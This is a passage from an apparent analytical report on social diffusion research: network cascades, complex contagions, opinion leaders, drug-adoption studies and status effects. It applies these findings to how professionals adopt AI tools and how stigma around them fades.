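So far we have assumed that everyone can see what everyone else does. In most industries people notice mainly their own contacts, and some people have many more contacts than others. Watts and Dodds simulated 10,000 people to test whether the best-connected matter most. Each person influenced a random set of others. In their main example, people adopted once about 18% of their contacts had. One person adopted at the start, and adoption spread until nobody else's threshold was met. Watts and Dodds then compared cascades started by an average person with cascades started by an "influential", someone in the top 10% by number of people influenced.

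Suppose people adopt once at least 18% of their contacts have. Someone with five contacts will adopt after one of them does, because one in five is 20%, but someone with six contacts needs to see two. A cascade can spread widely only if the people who need just one example form a connected group that extends throughout the population. This group, called the critical mass, may be a small part of the population, but once it adopts, the others see several adopters among their contacts and follow.

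Whether a critical mass exists depends on how many people each person influences. If the number is too low, the network splits into small groups that adoption can't spread between. If it is too high, almost everyone has too many contacts for one adopter to sway them. Watts and Dodds call the range between these limits the cascade window. Large cascades are possible only in this range, where almost anyone can start one.

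Influentials usually started only slightly larger cascades than average people. When people influenced three others on average, influentials reached about six directly, yet their cascades were barely larger than anyone else's. Their advantage was clearer near the edges of the range in which cascades are possible. In a narrow band near the upper edge, their advantage in cascade size even exceeded their advantage in direct contacts. One well-connected person is therefore most likely to make a difference in an industry close to a tipping point, but an observer can't easily tell which industries those are.

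Watts and Dodds then changed their assumptions in ways that might favour influentials. In one version the best-connected person influenced 119 others instead of 12, while the average stayed at three. At the lower edge of the window, influentials set off cascades more than ten times as large as average people did, though they reached only about six times as many people directly. But cascades were generally less successful than in the more equal network, because the people who might have passed the change along had fewer contacts. When Watts and Dodds divided the population into close-knit groups, influentials sometimes set off smaller cascades than average people. Their contacts tended to be other influentials, who were harder to persuade.

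The threshold rule makes well-connected people harder to persuade, since 18% of a long list of contacts is more people. Goldenberg and colleagues later objected that such people are also exposed to more adopters. Watts and Dodds had already tested a rule that doesn't make well-connected people harder to persuade, in which each contact with an adopter has a fixed chance of passing the change on, as with a disease. Cascades started by influentials were again larger than average, but never in proportion to the number of people the influentials reached directly. Highly connected people did become important among the earliest adopters when the network was sparse.

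Watts and Dodds compare cascades to forest fires, whose size depends on wind, heat and dry fuel and has little to do with the spark. After a large fire, people may look for something special about how it began. In the same way, they can easily mistake the first well-known user of a technology for the cause of its later spread.

Watts and Dodds's result applies only partly to fame because they deliberately left out media figures. A famous director reaches an entire industry at once, and few of the people who read about him can influence him in return. In their 2009 chapter, they note that researchers have done little to model media influence and personal influence together.

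Suppose everyone in the network also watches one celebrity and gives him the same weight as a colleague. When he adopts AI, everyone with four or fewer other contacts adopts it immediately, because he makes up at least a fifth of the people they watch. By a rough calculation, that is about 80% of the population if people have three contacts on average, and about 3% if they have ten. Fame could therefore matter far more among isolated freelancers than in a hospital or a law firm, where people have many colleagues to watch. This calculation may overstate the celebrity's influence, since people may give a stranger in the news much less weight than someone whose work they see every day.

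A close-knit group can start a cascade under conditions where one person can't. The 2009 chapter compares three starting points in networks made up of groups: one person, ten people scattered at random, and a close-knit group of ten. The close-knit group could start a cascade under the widest range of conditions. It could do so even when people had, on average, about ten times as many contacts as a person can have and still be swayed by a single adopter. Members of such a group support one another's choice, and some outsiders know several of them. A prominent law firm that puts a whole team on AI might therefore influence more people than a celebrated lawyer who adopts it alone, even if nobody is impressed by the firm's name.

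### When one example is not enough

Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, call something a simple contagion if contact with one source is enough to pass it on, as with a cold or a football score. A complex contagion needs two or more sources. They give four reasons why people might wait for several:

- An innovation may cost less, or be worth more, once others have adopted it.
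- People may doubt that it works until several colleagues use it.
- They may doubt that it is acceptable until several colleagues use it, and early users risk being shunned in the meantime.
- Excitement may build when people are together.

Doubts about the quality of AI's work relate to the second reason, and stigma relates to the third. Because of both, many people will probably wait for more than one example before adopting AI.

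Centola and Macy define a complex contagion as one that a person catches only after contact with more than one source, so repeated exposure to the same source is not enough. Someone who reads twenty articles about a famous director's use of AI has had twenty exposures to one source. A colleague who also uses AI would count as a second source.

Centola and Macy simulated diffusion among 40,000 people, each with eight neighbours who mostly knew one another, and replaced some local ties with random ties to distant people. When one adopting neighbour was enough to persuade someone, the random ties sped up the spread by carrying the change to new places. When people needed two, the change stopped spreading widely once about 10% of ties were random. When they needed three, the limit was about 3%. A single tie to a distant group shows its members only one adopter, so if they need more than one,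 nobody there adopts unless other ties reach the same people.

Centola and Macy also tested whether high-status people remove the need for confirmation from several contacts. They gave 5,000 of the 40,000 people in their model enough influence to persuade any neighbour alone, and nearly everyone had one such person nearby. Complex contagions still failed when too many ties were random, because the high-status people converted their own neighbours, who then had to persuade others without any special influence. Centola and Macy kept average influence constant by reducing everyone else's, so people needed three ordinary adopters among their contacts instead of two. A famous person's standing doesn't normally make colleagues less persuasive, so the test probably understates what status can do. Hubs didn't remove the need for confirmation either. A manager with many contacts may hear about an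 innovation first but adopt it late, because she also sees many colleagues who haven't adopted it.

Later work has weakened the claim that distant ties hinder complex contagions. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, let people who normally need two adopters occasionally act after seeing one. In a simulated network of 1,000 people, a 0.74% chance of doing so was enough for random distant ties to speed up the spread. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, varied both the chance of adopting after few examples and the chance after many. Even under the conditions that favoured clusters most, networks of close-knit clusters did better than random ones by a margin of 5% in only 22% of the combinations. Wan and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between random ties, which reach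 more people, and clustered ties, which give each person more confirmation.

The same trade-off suggests how fame could help even when most people want confirmation from at least two contacts before adopting. Suppose 10,000 people have eight randomly chosen contacts each, and an endorsement alone persuades 1% of them. That gives 100 adopters, but only about 27 people have two or more adopters among their contacts. If the endorsement persuades 5%, there are 500 adopters, and about 570 people have at least two among their contacts. Persuading five times as many people directly gives about twenty times as many people the confirmation they need. A weak endorsement's effect would therefore fade, while a somewhat more persuasive one could start adoption that ordinary users would continue to spread.

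*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on who influences whom in AI adoption. It used software logs to study which Microsoft engineers tried Copilot CLI, a coding agent, between January and April 2026. An engineer's odds of trying the tool in a given week were 54% higher if at least a quarter of the people they regularly exchanged code reviews with had used it in the previous two weeks than if none had. The odds were 216% higher if more than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had used it, and 82% higher if their direct manager had.

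One person in the right position can therefore affect whether others adopt a tool, though a manager's example may also act as an instruction. Murphy-Hill and colleagues hold the week and the company division constant, but they can't tell influence from similarity, since similar engineers tend to work together and might have adopted the tool at the same time anyway. All three authors work for Microsoft, which sells the tool. The link between colleagues' choices also appeared at a company where Butler and colleagues had found no detectable penalty for using AI. If colleagues did influence one another there, they probably did so by showing that the tool was useful, because there was little stigma to remove.

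## What adoption records show about well-connected adopters

Watts and Dodds chose the rules by which people in their simulations adopted. Testing whether well-connected people speed up adoption in real life requires records of who adopted, when, and who knew whom. Few such records exist. The most useful come from an online community and from doctors, whose prescriptions are dated.

### Whether hubs predict a success

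Goldenberg, Han, Lehmann and Hong (2009), in *The Role of Hubs in the Adoption Process*, come closest to directly testing whether well-connected adopters predict spread. They studied Cyworld, a South Korean social network whose members decorated their personal pages with free items. They used the Bass model to forecast how many people around a hub, or well-connected member, would adopt an item the day after the hub did. Actual adoption exceeded the forecast in 106 of 113 cases, when about half would be expected if the forecasts were unbiased and hubs made no difference.

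One study of adoption records compared innovative hubs, well-connected people who tend to adopt without waiting for others, with follower hubs, who adopt after people around them have. Innovative hubs did more to speed up the spread of an item, but follower hubs had about seven times as much effect on how many people eventually adopted it, plausibly because their tastes are closer to everyone else's. The prominent adopters who make headlines are nearly always early ones, but on this evidence, how widely an industry eventually adopts AI may depend more on well-connected people who adopt later.

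Goldenberg and colleagues also used the choices of a panel of 280 hubs to predict, once an item had reached 5% adoption, whether it would be a big success or a modest one. The panel was right 70% of the time, compared with 56.7% for people who were not hubs. Suppose the panel errs equally often in both directions. If a forecaster thinks big and modest successes are equally likely, a prediction of a big success should raise their estimated chance of one from 50% to 70%. If only one item in five becomes a big success, the same prediction raises it from 20% to 37%, because modest successes are more numerous and the panel will mistake many of them for big ones.

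One famous adopter is a much smaller sample than 280 hubs. If the hubs chose independently, a majority vote of all 280 could be right 70% of the time even if each hub were right only about 52% of the time. If the hubs mostly copied one another, a single hub would be nearly as good a guide as the whole panel.

The disagreement with Watts and Dodds is about whether people respond to the number of adopters they see or to the share of their contacts who have adopted. Suppose 5% of a network has adopted, scattered at random. If everyone needs to see two adopters, 96% of hubs with 100 contacts have seen enough, compared with 9% of ordinary members with ten contacts, so hubs adopt early. If everyone instead needs 18% of their contacts to have adopted, ordinary members still need two adopters and their figure stays at 9%. But hubs now need 18, which almost none of them have, so they adopt late.

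A couple of examples may convince people who doubt that a tool works, however many colleagues they have. People who worry about disapproval are more likely to care what most of their circle does. Cyworld's items were free and carried no stigma, so well-connected users had little reason to hold back. In an industry hostile to AI, a well-connected person has more people to offend and could easily adopt later than average.

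Goldenberg and colleagues also studied only items that had already become popular. Their panel could help distinguish big successes from modest ones, but their results don't show how often the same hubs adopted items that never became popular.

### Influence or marketing

The Cyworld result also doesn't show why people near a hub adopted. The hub may have persuaded them, or something else may have reached the hub and its neighbours at about the same time. The sociologist Max Weber gave the example of people in a street who all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain, reacting to the rain and not to one another.

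*Medical Innovation* (1966), by the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel, followed 125 doctors in four small Illinois cities after the antibiotic tetracycline went on sale in November 1953. Interviewers asked the doctors to name up to three colleagues they discussed medical practice with and up to three they sought advice from. The researchers took the date of each doctor's first tetracycline prescription from prescription records. Within 17 months, 87% had prescribed it. Later writers often cited the study as proof that innovations spread from colleague to colleague, but that interpretation has been questioned.

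The first re-analyses weakened this conclusion. *Social Contagion and Innovation* (Burt, 1987) concluded that influence between doctors was not the main factor in the drug's spread. *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) then examined the drug companies' marketing at the time. Lederle, the first company to sell tetracycline, budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year, about two a week. It also placed 26 advertisements in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and sent sales representatives to doctors everywhere. One representative recalled that Lederle had "swamped" doctors with the brand name.

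Doctors also had good reasons of their own to switch, and little uncertainty for a respected colleague to resolve. Tetracycline had fewer side effects than the three similar antibiotics already on sale, and it cost patients the same. Reports of side effects had recently cut the market share of one of those three from 38% to 5% in four months. Because doctors used these drugs for acute infections, they could quickly see whether tetracycline worked.

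Van den Bulte and Lilien estimated the odds that a doctor would first prescribe tetracycline in a given month. They took into account the doctor's age, hospital position, interest in science and number of journals received, and how many of the doctor's contacts had already adopted the drug. At first, influence between colleagues seemed strong, because doctors with the most exposure to earlier adopters had two to three times the odds of doctors with none.

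They then added the number of pages tetracycline makers had bought in three widely read medical magazines, with the effect of each month's advertising fading by a quarter every month. The apparent influence of colleagues was no longer statistically significant on any of their four measures, and it turned slightly negative on two. Their estimates imply that Lederle's advertising at its peak multiplied a doctor's monthly odds of adopting by about 3.5, compared with no advertising.

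Van den Bulte and Lilien also tested whether doctors whom many colleagues named for advice or discussion adopted earlier. Once they controlled for the number of journals each doctor received, these nominations no longer helped predict adoption. Opinion leaders had apparently adopted early because they read more, which a forecaster could measure without knowing anything about their influence.

Their measure of marketing is crude, however. It varied from month to month but was the same for every doctor, and it rose almost in step with the number of adopters, so almost anything else that grew over the same months could have produced a similar result. A later analysis of the same data, which allowed each city and month its own baseline rate of adoption, found that the network did contribute and that the marketing result was misleading.

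Van den Bulte and Lilien also accept that their model could hide a moderate influence from colleagues, because it doesn't separate hearing about a drug from deciding whether to use it. The doctors' own accounts, which they reproduce from the original research, suggest that colleagues mattered mostly at the end:

| Source | Credited with the original influence | Credited with the most influence | Named as the last source before adopting |
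|---|---|---|---|
| Sales representatives | 57% | 38% | 5% |
| Direct mail | 18% | 8% | 14% |
| Journal articles | 7% | 23% | 21% |
| Colleagues | 7% | 20% | 28% |

Few doctors first heard of the drug from colleagues, but colleagues were the source doctors most often named as the last they consulted. Doctors may not have known what influenced them, and few people like to admit that a sales visit changed their minds. Still, the pattern fits the Bass model, in which outside influence starts adoption and imitation takes over later.

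A company that signs up a famous adopter for an AI tool usually advertises heavily in the same months, and may cut the price or release a better version. Van den Bulte and Lilien point out that adoption can follow an S-curve without any imitation if the price drops steadily and the amounts people are willing to pay follow a bell curve.

### Doctors facing a riskier choice

Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente (2011), in *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, repeated the test with better data and a drug that doctors had more reason to hesitate to prescribe. The drug treated a chronic viral infection that can be fatal, and doctors could not quickly see whether it was working. An editorial in a leading medical journal had advised restraint until more was known about long-term treatment. Of the 185 doctors in the analysis, from San Francisco, Los Angeles and New York,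 65 (35%) prescribed the drug within 17 months, well below the rate for tetracycline over the same period.

Each doctor named up to eight colleagues with whom they discussed the disease and up to eight to whom they referred patients. The researchers also knew how many sales visits each doctor received each month, so they didn't have to assume that marketing reached everyone equally. They also gave each month its own baseline, which removed the effect of any news that reached all the doctors at once.

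After these controls, colleagues still influenced one another, but unexpectedly, only the amount they prescribed mattered. Doctors were no more likely to adopt because colleagues they had named had adopted, or because those colleagues had prescribed the drug in the previous month. Ten more prescriptions from a named colleague raised a doctor's odds of adopting in the following month by roughly 10%. One sales visit raised them by about 45%, and less than half of that effect carried over to the next month.

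The estimate for colleagues is fragile. It only just reached statistical significance, is based on 65 adopters, and comes from the only one of three measures of influence that showed an effect, though that measure also fitted the data best. The researchers think heavy prescribers were more credible because they had more experience with the drug. If the same holds for AI, a well-known lawyer who announces that she uses an AI tool but rarely opens it would have little effect on colleagues who can see how she works, though colleagues who know her only from the news wouldn't know how little she uses it.

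Doctors who received more nominations from colleagues adopted the drug earlier, even after the researchers controlled for sales visits, past prescribing and influence from others. Each nomination raised the monthly odds of adoption by about 16%. This supports Goldenberg and colleagues' view that hubs adopt early. They attributed this to hubs' greater exposure to other adopters, but here the well-connected doctors were ahead for other reasons too. These doctors were also about as responsive to colleagues as anyone else, whether exposure was measured by the number or the share of colleagues who had adopted. In Los Angeles and New York, however, the survey took place ten months after the launch, so some doctors may have received nominations because they were already using the drug.

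Doctors' ratings of their own influence correlated only weakly with the number of nominations they received (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). Those who rated themselves highly responded less to what their colleagues prescribed, and colleagues' influence was detectable only among the 43% who rated their own leadership lowest. A celebrated adopter is therefore unlikely to sway other people who see themselves as authorities, though the rest of an industry may be watching those people.

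Iyengar and colleagues used their estimates to compare two ways of launching the drug. In one, the most-nominated doctor in each of the three cities adopts in the first month and writes ten more prescriptions a month than usual, roughly double what these leaders actually prescribed. In the other, each of the 185 doctors gets one extra sales visit. The visits win more adopters at first, but their effect fades while the leaders' effect keeps growing. The leaders' total overtakes the visits' total after eight months, or after twelve in the version of the model that lets self-rated leaders respond less to their peers. A forecaster who looked for a jump in adoption in the weeks after the leaders adopted would therefore find very little.

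This calculation concerns local leaders. Iyengar and colleagues explain that most doctors may respect nationally famous experts for their research but see them as less like themselves than local colleagues who treat similar patients under similar conditions. Fame and local standing can overlap, though, as the national figures who practised in the three cities also received many nominations from local doctors.

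The researchers warn that opinion leaders are likely to resist a new product that threatens their norms or power, and that people at the edge of the network then adopt it first. This matters for a stigmatised technology such as AI that writes, draws or edits, which threatens skills on which many creative professionals have built their standing. In such a field, the first adopters may be people with few ties and little to lose, and a lack of respected adopters would be weak evidence of how useful the technology is.

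Studies of other drugs and other stages of use suggest that influence between colleagues is real but modest. In *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, Manchanda, Xie and Youn (2008) found that both marketing and nearby adopters affected whether doctors in Manhattan adopted a drug. They estimated that influence between doctors added about 11% to marketing's direct effect, an addition they call the social multiplier. In the stigma model, which uses invented starting values, each extra adopter eventually brings in about one more, an addition of 100%. If real professions are closer to the Manhattan figure, the knock-on effects of an endorsement are about a ninth as large as that model implies.

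Well-connected people may also matter more for getting colleagues to try something than for getting them to keep using it. *Social Contagion in New Product Trial and Repeat* analyzes how doctors took up a risky prescription drug. Well-connected doctors who prescribed a lot of the drug influenced whether others tried it, but not whether those others prescribed it again. Immediate colleagues influenced both, though few doctors had named these colleagues as people they consulted or sent patients to. The researchers suggest that doctors wanted information to reduce the risk when first trying the drug, and wanted to fit in when deciding whether to continue. Doctors of middle status were the most open to influence at this later stage.

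If AI follows the same pattern, a prominent adopter could produce a burst of trials that soon fades, because whether people keep using a tool would depend on their coworkers' habits. A survey of whether people have ever used AI would count that burst as uptake, so a survey of use in the past week would be less misleading.

### Trials that recruit opinion leaders

Observational records can't fully separate influence from the other reasons connected people adopt together. Randomised trials can, because chance decides which hospitals or medical practices get an opinion leader's help. Marketing, news and the quality of what is being adopted should then affect the groups with and without that help equally.

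Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, has pooled trials of this kind. The latest version of its review, *Are local opinion leaders effective in promoting best practice of healthcare professionals*, appeared in 2019 and covers 24 trials published up to July 2018. The trials involved at least 337 hospitals, 350 primary care practices and 3,005 professionals, mostly doctors and mostly in North America. In most trials, researchers found the leaders by asking professionals whom they turned to for advice, so these were opinion leaders in the strict sense. The leaders then taught colleagues informally, ran small groups or made outreach visits to promote treatments already supported by good evidence.

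In the trials of opinion leaders, the median gain in how often professionals followed the recommended practice was 10.8 percentage points, with the middle half of results between 3.5 and 14.6 points. The typical follow-up lasted a year. When opinion leaders were the only intervention and the comparison group got none, the median gain was 9.15 points, and the middle half of results ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 15. Cochrane rates the certainty of this evidence as moderate. Too few trials measured patients' health to show whether it improved, and none reported what the leaders cost.

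An earlier version of the review covered 18 trials and had a slightly higher median of 12 points. *Gathering opinion leader data for a tailored implementation intervention in secondary healthcare* gives its full range, from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 72. Because the results vary so widely, the median is a poor guide to what any particular leader will achieve. The reviewers also can't tell which ways of teaching colleagues work best, because most trials described their leaders' work so briefly. For this reason, the researchers in *It depends*, an overview of 86 systematic reviews, question how useful the opinion-leader review is, noting that it can't show what makes a leader effective or whether a team works better than one person.

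A gain of about 11 points in a year is large, about as much as an average product in the Bass model gains in its best year. But compliance measures how often professionals follow a recommendation, and many of them may already have been following it some of the time. Colleagues also knew and trusted the trial leaders, who spent time teaching and promoted practices that guidelines already supported. A film star or famous programmer who adopts an AI tool has no such relationship with most people who hear about it and doesn't teach them, and the tool may lack similar evidence. The average effect of that example is therefore probably well below 11 points.

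The trials offer a model for firms that want AI to spread among their staff. The researchers tested something close to management giving a respected colleague time to teach a tool. A forecaster could treat such programmes as a better sign of coming uptake than a public endorsement.

### Early buyers who signal failure

Some people's early choices lower the odds that others will follow. In *Harbingers of Failure*, Anderson, Lin and colleagues (2015) identified shoppers who systematically buy new products that fail. The more of a new product these shoppers bought, the less likely it was to succeed.

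*Big Data Knows You Like Losers* describes an analysis of more than 10 million transactions from 111 American convenience stores belonging to one chain. The records covered nearly 128,000 frequent customers over two years. It reports that strong early sales mattered less than who was buying, and that purchases by shoppers who had previously bought failed products were a warning sign. HKUST (2017), a report from the Hong Kong university where one of the researchers worked, describes these shoppers as outliers with niche preferences. It gives Frito Lay Lemonade as an example of a product that did well in its pilot and then failed.

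A made-up example shows how strong early sales can mislead. Suppose a town has 100,000 shoppers, and 5,000 of them have unusual tastes and try new things quickly. Snack A appeals to 30% of the unusual shoppers and 1% of the rest, while Snack B appeals to 10% of both groups. Among the shoppers who would like each snack, 25% of the unusual ones and 2% of the others try it in the first month. Snack A then has 394 buyers and Snack B has 315, so A looks more promising. But A can never have more than 2,450 buyers, while B can reach 10,000. A retailer could have noticed the difference by checking who the early buyers were, since unusual shoppers made up 95% of A's and 40% of B's.

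Early sales of Snack A are a bad sign when they come mostly from the unusual shoppers, because those shoppers' purchases are poor evidence of what other people want. This is true even though the shoppers don't influence anyone else. Prominent adopters of AI can mislead in the same way, even if they keep their prestige. A director with a large budget, a taste for technical novelty and staff to fix the errors may value a video tool that would be useless to a small production company. The Dutch farmers who copied the large farms' machinery also wrongly assumed that those farms' needs resembled their own.

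The American Marketing Association's *Where Your Customers Live Can Predict Product Success* summarises a follow-up study that found the same pattern in places. Households in some zip codes tend to buy products that retailers later discontinue. With purchases by other customers held constant, failed products had sold more in these areas than successful ones had. Whole communities can therefore share unusual tastes, and enthusiasm within one may not spread to others. A forecaster who relies on a trade press that covers a few studios in one city, or on programmers who mostly read one another's posts, could similarly overestimate how widespread enthusiasm is.

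These goods are cheap, and a convenience store drops a slow seller within months. Firms keep AI tools longer, and the tools keep improving, so one that suits only enthusiasts this year may suit many more people next year. Shoppers also give little thought to their reputations when they buy crisps and lemonade. The retail evidence is therefore a weak guide to how fast a profession will adopt AI.

Anderson and colleagues' method applies to AI better than their result does. They could identify who bought failed products because the stores' records included those products, whereas Goldenberg and colleagues' data covered only popular items. To apply the same test to a well-known adopter of AI, a forecaster would list the new technologies that person had taken up early, including forgotten ones, and count how many spread. An adopter whose earlier choices mostly caught on deserves more weight than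 one who tries everything, however famous either is.

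## How respected organisations and professionals spread contested practices

Buying an unpopular lemonade doesn't damage anyone's reputation, so testing whether respected adopters reduce stigma requires a practice that many people thought it wrong, disloyal or unprofessional to adopt. Researchers have studied several, including benefits for employees' unmarried partners, low-prestige work at elite law firms, and robots in operating theatres.

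### When a known opponent adopts

Domestic partner benefits extend health insurance and other employee benefits to unmarried partners, including same-sex partners, who could not marry anywhere in the United States before 2004. Some customers and religious groups objected to the benefits on moral grounds. In *The Nixon-in-China Effect*, Briscoe and Safford (2008) traced how the benefits spread through the Fortune 500 from 1990 to 2005 and found that they became widespread after companies known for resisting activists adopted them. The title refers to President Richard Nixon, whose long record as an anti-communist made it easier for him to visit China in 1972.

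Companies with liberal-leaning employees are more likely to go along with activists' requests, so other executives would have learned little from seeing one of them adopt a contested practice. A company with a record of refusing such requests must have had a stronger reason to adopt it, such as evidence that the backlash would be small.

A made-up example shows how much the adopter's record can matter. Suppose executives think there is a 30% chance that the benefits are safe, meaning customers won't punish a company for offering them. An admired company that likes to be first has an 80% chance of adopting if they are safe and a 60% chance if they are not. Its adoption should raise the executives' estimate only to 36%. A company that has always refused activists has a 20% chance of adopting if the benefits are safe and a 2% chance if they are not. Its adoption should raise their estimate to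 81%.

The estimate should rise to 81% only if the executives were watching that particular company. If there are 50 such companies, each deciding independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one adopts even if the benefits are unsafe, so news that some former opponent has adopted should raise the estimate only to 40%. Journalists report conversions because they are surprising, and a large industry will nearly always have one. A director's change of mind about AI is therefore better evidence if a forecaster had named him in advance as someone to watch.

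Briscoe and Safford's result could also arise without any influence between companies. Firms that resist activists may be the last to respond to changing public opinion, so their adoption may show that the objections have already weakened. Their adoption would then predict wide adoption without causing it. In *Movement-Led Institutional Change* (2018), Briscoe and Safford returned to the same benefits and argued that the uncertainty facing decision makers changes as a controversial practice spreads. Whether activists, corporate elites or middle managers can influence a company therefore depends on how far the practice has spread. An endorsement that would have reassured executives in the first years might be irrelevant once their main question is how to run the scheme.

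### What high status protects

Sociologists' theory of middle-status conformity offers an explanation for why an admired adopter's choice may be weak evidence of what is safe for others. It holds that people and firms in the middle of a hierarchy conform most, while those at the top and bottom feel freer to deviate. In their 2001 version, Damon Phillips and Ezra Zuckerman reasoned that an audience first decides who is worth considering and then chooses among them. Firms at the top are sure of being considered and firms at the bottom have no chance, so deviating does not change whether they are considered. Firms in the middle could be ruled out if they do something odd.

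Phillips and Zuckerman found that middle-status law firms in Silicon Valley were the least likely to announce a family law practice, which corporate lawyers look down on. They also found that middle-status securities analysts were the least likely to advise clients to sell a share. *Squeezed in the Middle* reports experiments in which middle-status people were less creative than people of high or low status when others were evaluating them.

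If the theory holds for AI, it gives mid-ranking directors another reason not to judge their own risk by a celebrated colleague's.

But the freedom of people at the top has limits. Phillips, Turco and Zuckerman (2013), in *Betrayal as Market Barrier*, examined the 19 top-ranked law firms in Boston. Fourteen did some family law, such as divorce and custody cases. Only two represented injured people suing for compensation, and both were trial firms that did no transactional work for corporations. The 17 corporate firms took no injury cases, although lawyers regard injury work more highly than family law, so low prestige can't explain why the firms avoided it.

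Phillips and colleagues interviewed 36 people, including 16 corporate clients of high-status law firms. The clients thought family law was an odd fit for these firms but didn't much care. However, they saw injury suits against companies as disloyal, and one company's chief lawyer said a firm that took them on would instantly lose credibility. Clients objected more strongly when they were more exposed themselves. Health-care companies that sold drugs or devices to consumers objected more than technology companies that sold equipment to businesses. Executives of listed companies also objected more, because their boards and shareholders might notice. Several lawyers recalled that a corporate firm had been able to sue tobacco companies without upsetting its other clients, because those clients no longer identified with the tobacco industry.

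No top corporate firm did injury work, so the clients were predicting their reactions, and nobody observed a firm losing business over it. Still, the firms behaved as though the threat was real, and a re-analysis of 50 years of Silicon Valley listings showed the same preference for family law over injury work. Phillips and colleagues conclude that audiences judge a firm's commitment to serving them as well as its ability to do so. Audiences give a high-status firm the benefit of the doubt when it does something unusual, but not when it seems to have joined the other side.

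People object to AI on grounds of both quality and loyalty. An established film composer who uses it to write part of a score can easily persuade listeners that he still knows how to compose. The musicians who expected to play on that score may think he has sided with the studio against them, and his awards won't change their minds. A prominent adopter could therefore settle doubts about quality without resolving the complaint about loyalty, and could even make that complaint worse.

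Hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes, show how a charge of disloyalty can fade. Phillips and colleagues cite a history by Paul Hirsch, who found that investment banks refused to represent hostile buyers until major corporations began making such bids themselves. Corporate executives had called the earlier, outside buyers pirates and sharks, but once corporations were the buyers, people talked about takeovers as contests and games. The stigma on the banks came from their clients' disapproval, so it went away when the clients took up the practice. A prestigious bank that had represented hostile buyers earlier might only have lost business.

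Corporations that had once condemned takeovers resemble the resistant companies that Briscoe and Safford studied. In both cases, the adopters that mattered were those whose objections others had feared. If professionals in an industry hide their AI use from clients, seeing clients start to use AI openly might reassure them more than seeing a famous colleague do so.

Middle-status conformity holds only under certain conditions. Phillips and Zuckerman limited it to hierarchies stable enough that people at the top feel secure, but where people can still fall. Prato, Kypraios and colleagues (2019), in *Middle-Status Conformity Revisited*, tested a further condition with American symphony orchestras from 1918 to 1969. They separated the status conductors earned through their work from the status they inherited from their origins. German and Austrian conductors had high inherited status, and among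 them those with middling success conformed most, as the theory predicts. Among other conductors, the most and least successful conformed more than those in between.

On this evidence, success alone did not make conductors feel free to deviate. Acar and colleagues found that engineers who appeared to use AI faced a larger penalty if they were women or older. Distinguished adopters from these groups probably take a bigger risk than equally distinguished colleagues, so their use of AI is better evidence that it has become acceptable.

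### Who adopts first and who influences others

Hu and Van den Bulte (2014), in *Nonmonotonic Status Effects in New Product Adoption*, found that scientists of middle status were the first to adopt kits for site-directed mutagenesis, a way of making a chosen change in a gene. Scientists had found the technique cumbersome until 1988, when companies began to sell kits with the materials and step-by-step instructions. Hu and Van den Bulte measured status by how often other researchers cited a scientist's work and by how central the scientist was in the network of collaborators. They compared scientists who adopted at a given time with others who had not yet adopted.

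The study covered 8,259 life scientists over about a decade. According to the trade magazine Lab Manager, scientists ranked in the top 30–40% by citations had about twice the odds of starting to use a kit as those in the top 10%, and about one and a half times the odds of those in the bottom 10%. The most eminent scientists were therefore the slowest of the three groups to adopt kits.

Middle-status scientists were also the easiest to influence. When one more past collaborator adopted the kit, a scientist in the top 40–50% had about twice the odds of following as one at either extreme. But high-status scientists had the most influence over others. Van den Bulte warned that marketing only to eminent scientists might slow a product's acceptance, because they took the longest to convert.

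For a forecaster, how much influence someone has is therefore a separate question from when they use it. If AI spreads as the kits did, the most respected people in an industry will mostly adopt it after many of their mid-ranking colleagues. Their example may still speed up adoption, but use would already be growing by then.

Middle-status law firms in Phillips and Zuckerman's study avoided family law, while middle-status scientists in Hu and Van den Bulte's study were quick to buy kits. The likely reason is that a family law practice threatened a firm's standing, whereas a kit helped a scientist publish faster and so gain respect. Van den Bulte told Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine, that people in the middle adopt first only if they expect a product to raise their status. He thinks they are the most sensitive to gaining or losing status, while people at the top feel secure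 and people at the bottom expect nobody to notice what they do.

If both results hold for AI, mid-ranking people would hold back while using AI was embarrassing and adopt it quickly once it seemed to help their careers. A change in their behaviour would then be a better sign of falling stigma than adoption by famous people. Almog's freelancers probably still found AI use embarrassing, since they used less of it when an evaluator could see. Microsoft's engineers were comfortable disclosing their use, so the stigma had probably faded for them.

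### Surgical robots

The first hospitals to buy surgical robots risked their reputations. The robots, which a surgeon controls from a console to move instruments inside the patient, were expensive and hard to learn, and there was no tangible evidence at the time that they benefited patients. *How Early Implementations Influence Later Adoptions of Innovation* (Compagni, Mele and Ravasi, 2015) followed their spread through the Italian health system from 1999 to 2010. According to Bocconi University, where two of the three researchers worked, they conducted 191 interviews, including some with hospitals that had not adopted the robots, and read 425 newspaper and scientific articles.

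Peripheral hospitals were among the pioneers of robotic surgery, and many hoped to gain status by becoming what Compagni and colleagues call "exemplary users". Others adopted it because their culture was open to new things. The first attempts were likely to fail, and many hospitals gave up. Those seeking status kept experimenting and told others what they had learned, stressing the benefits. Their reports reduced the risk for the next adopters, many of which were also peripheral hospitals and had mixed results. Newspapers and television then began to report favourably on the robots, some patients would accept only robotic surgery, and many hospitals felt they had to buy a robot to stay competitive.

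*Robotics in general surgery* (2003) describes an early programme of this kind at the Misericordia Hospital in Grosseto, a provincial town in Tuscany. Surgeons there operated on 193 patients with a robot between October 2000 and November 2002 and published the results in an American journal. In Compagni and colleagues' account, the pioneers stood to gain prominence by adopting robots. Someone looking back from 2010 might therefore have seen hospitals like this as prominent adopters and concluded that their prominence had helped the robots to spread, when it may have come from adopting them.

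Their account relies on what people remembered and chose to tell interviewers. Imitation was not the only influence on adoption either. *'When the Time Comes'* (2018) measured the time between decisions to adopt a robot in pairs of Italian hospitals. Regional governance and technology policies helped predict the gap, as did professional factors. A hospital in a region that encouraged robots could therefore have adopted one soon after a pioneer for reasons unrelated to the pioneer's example.

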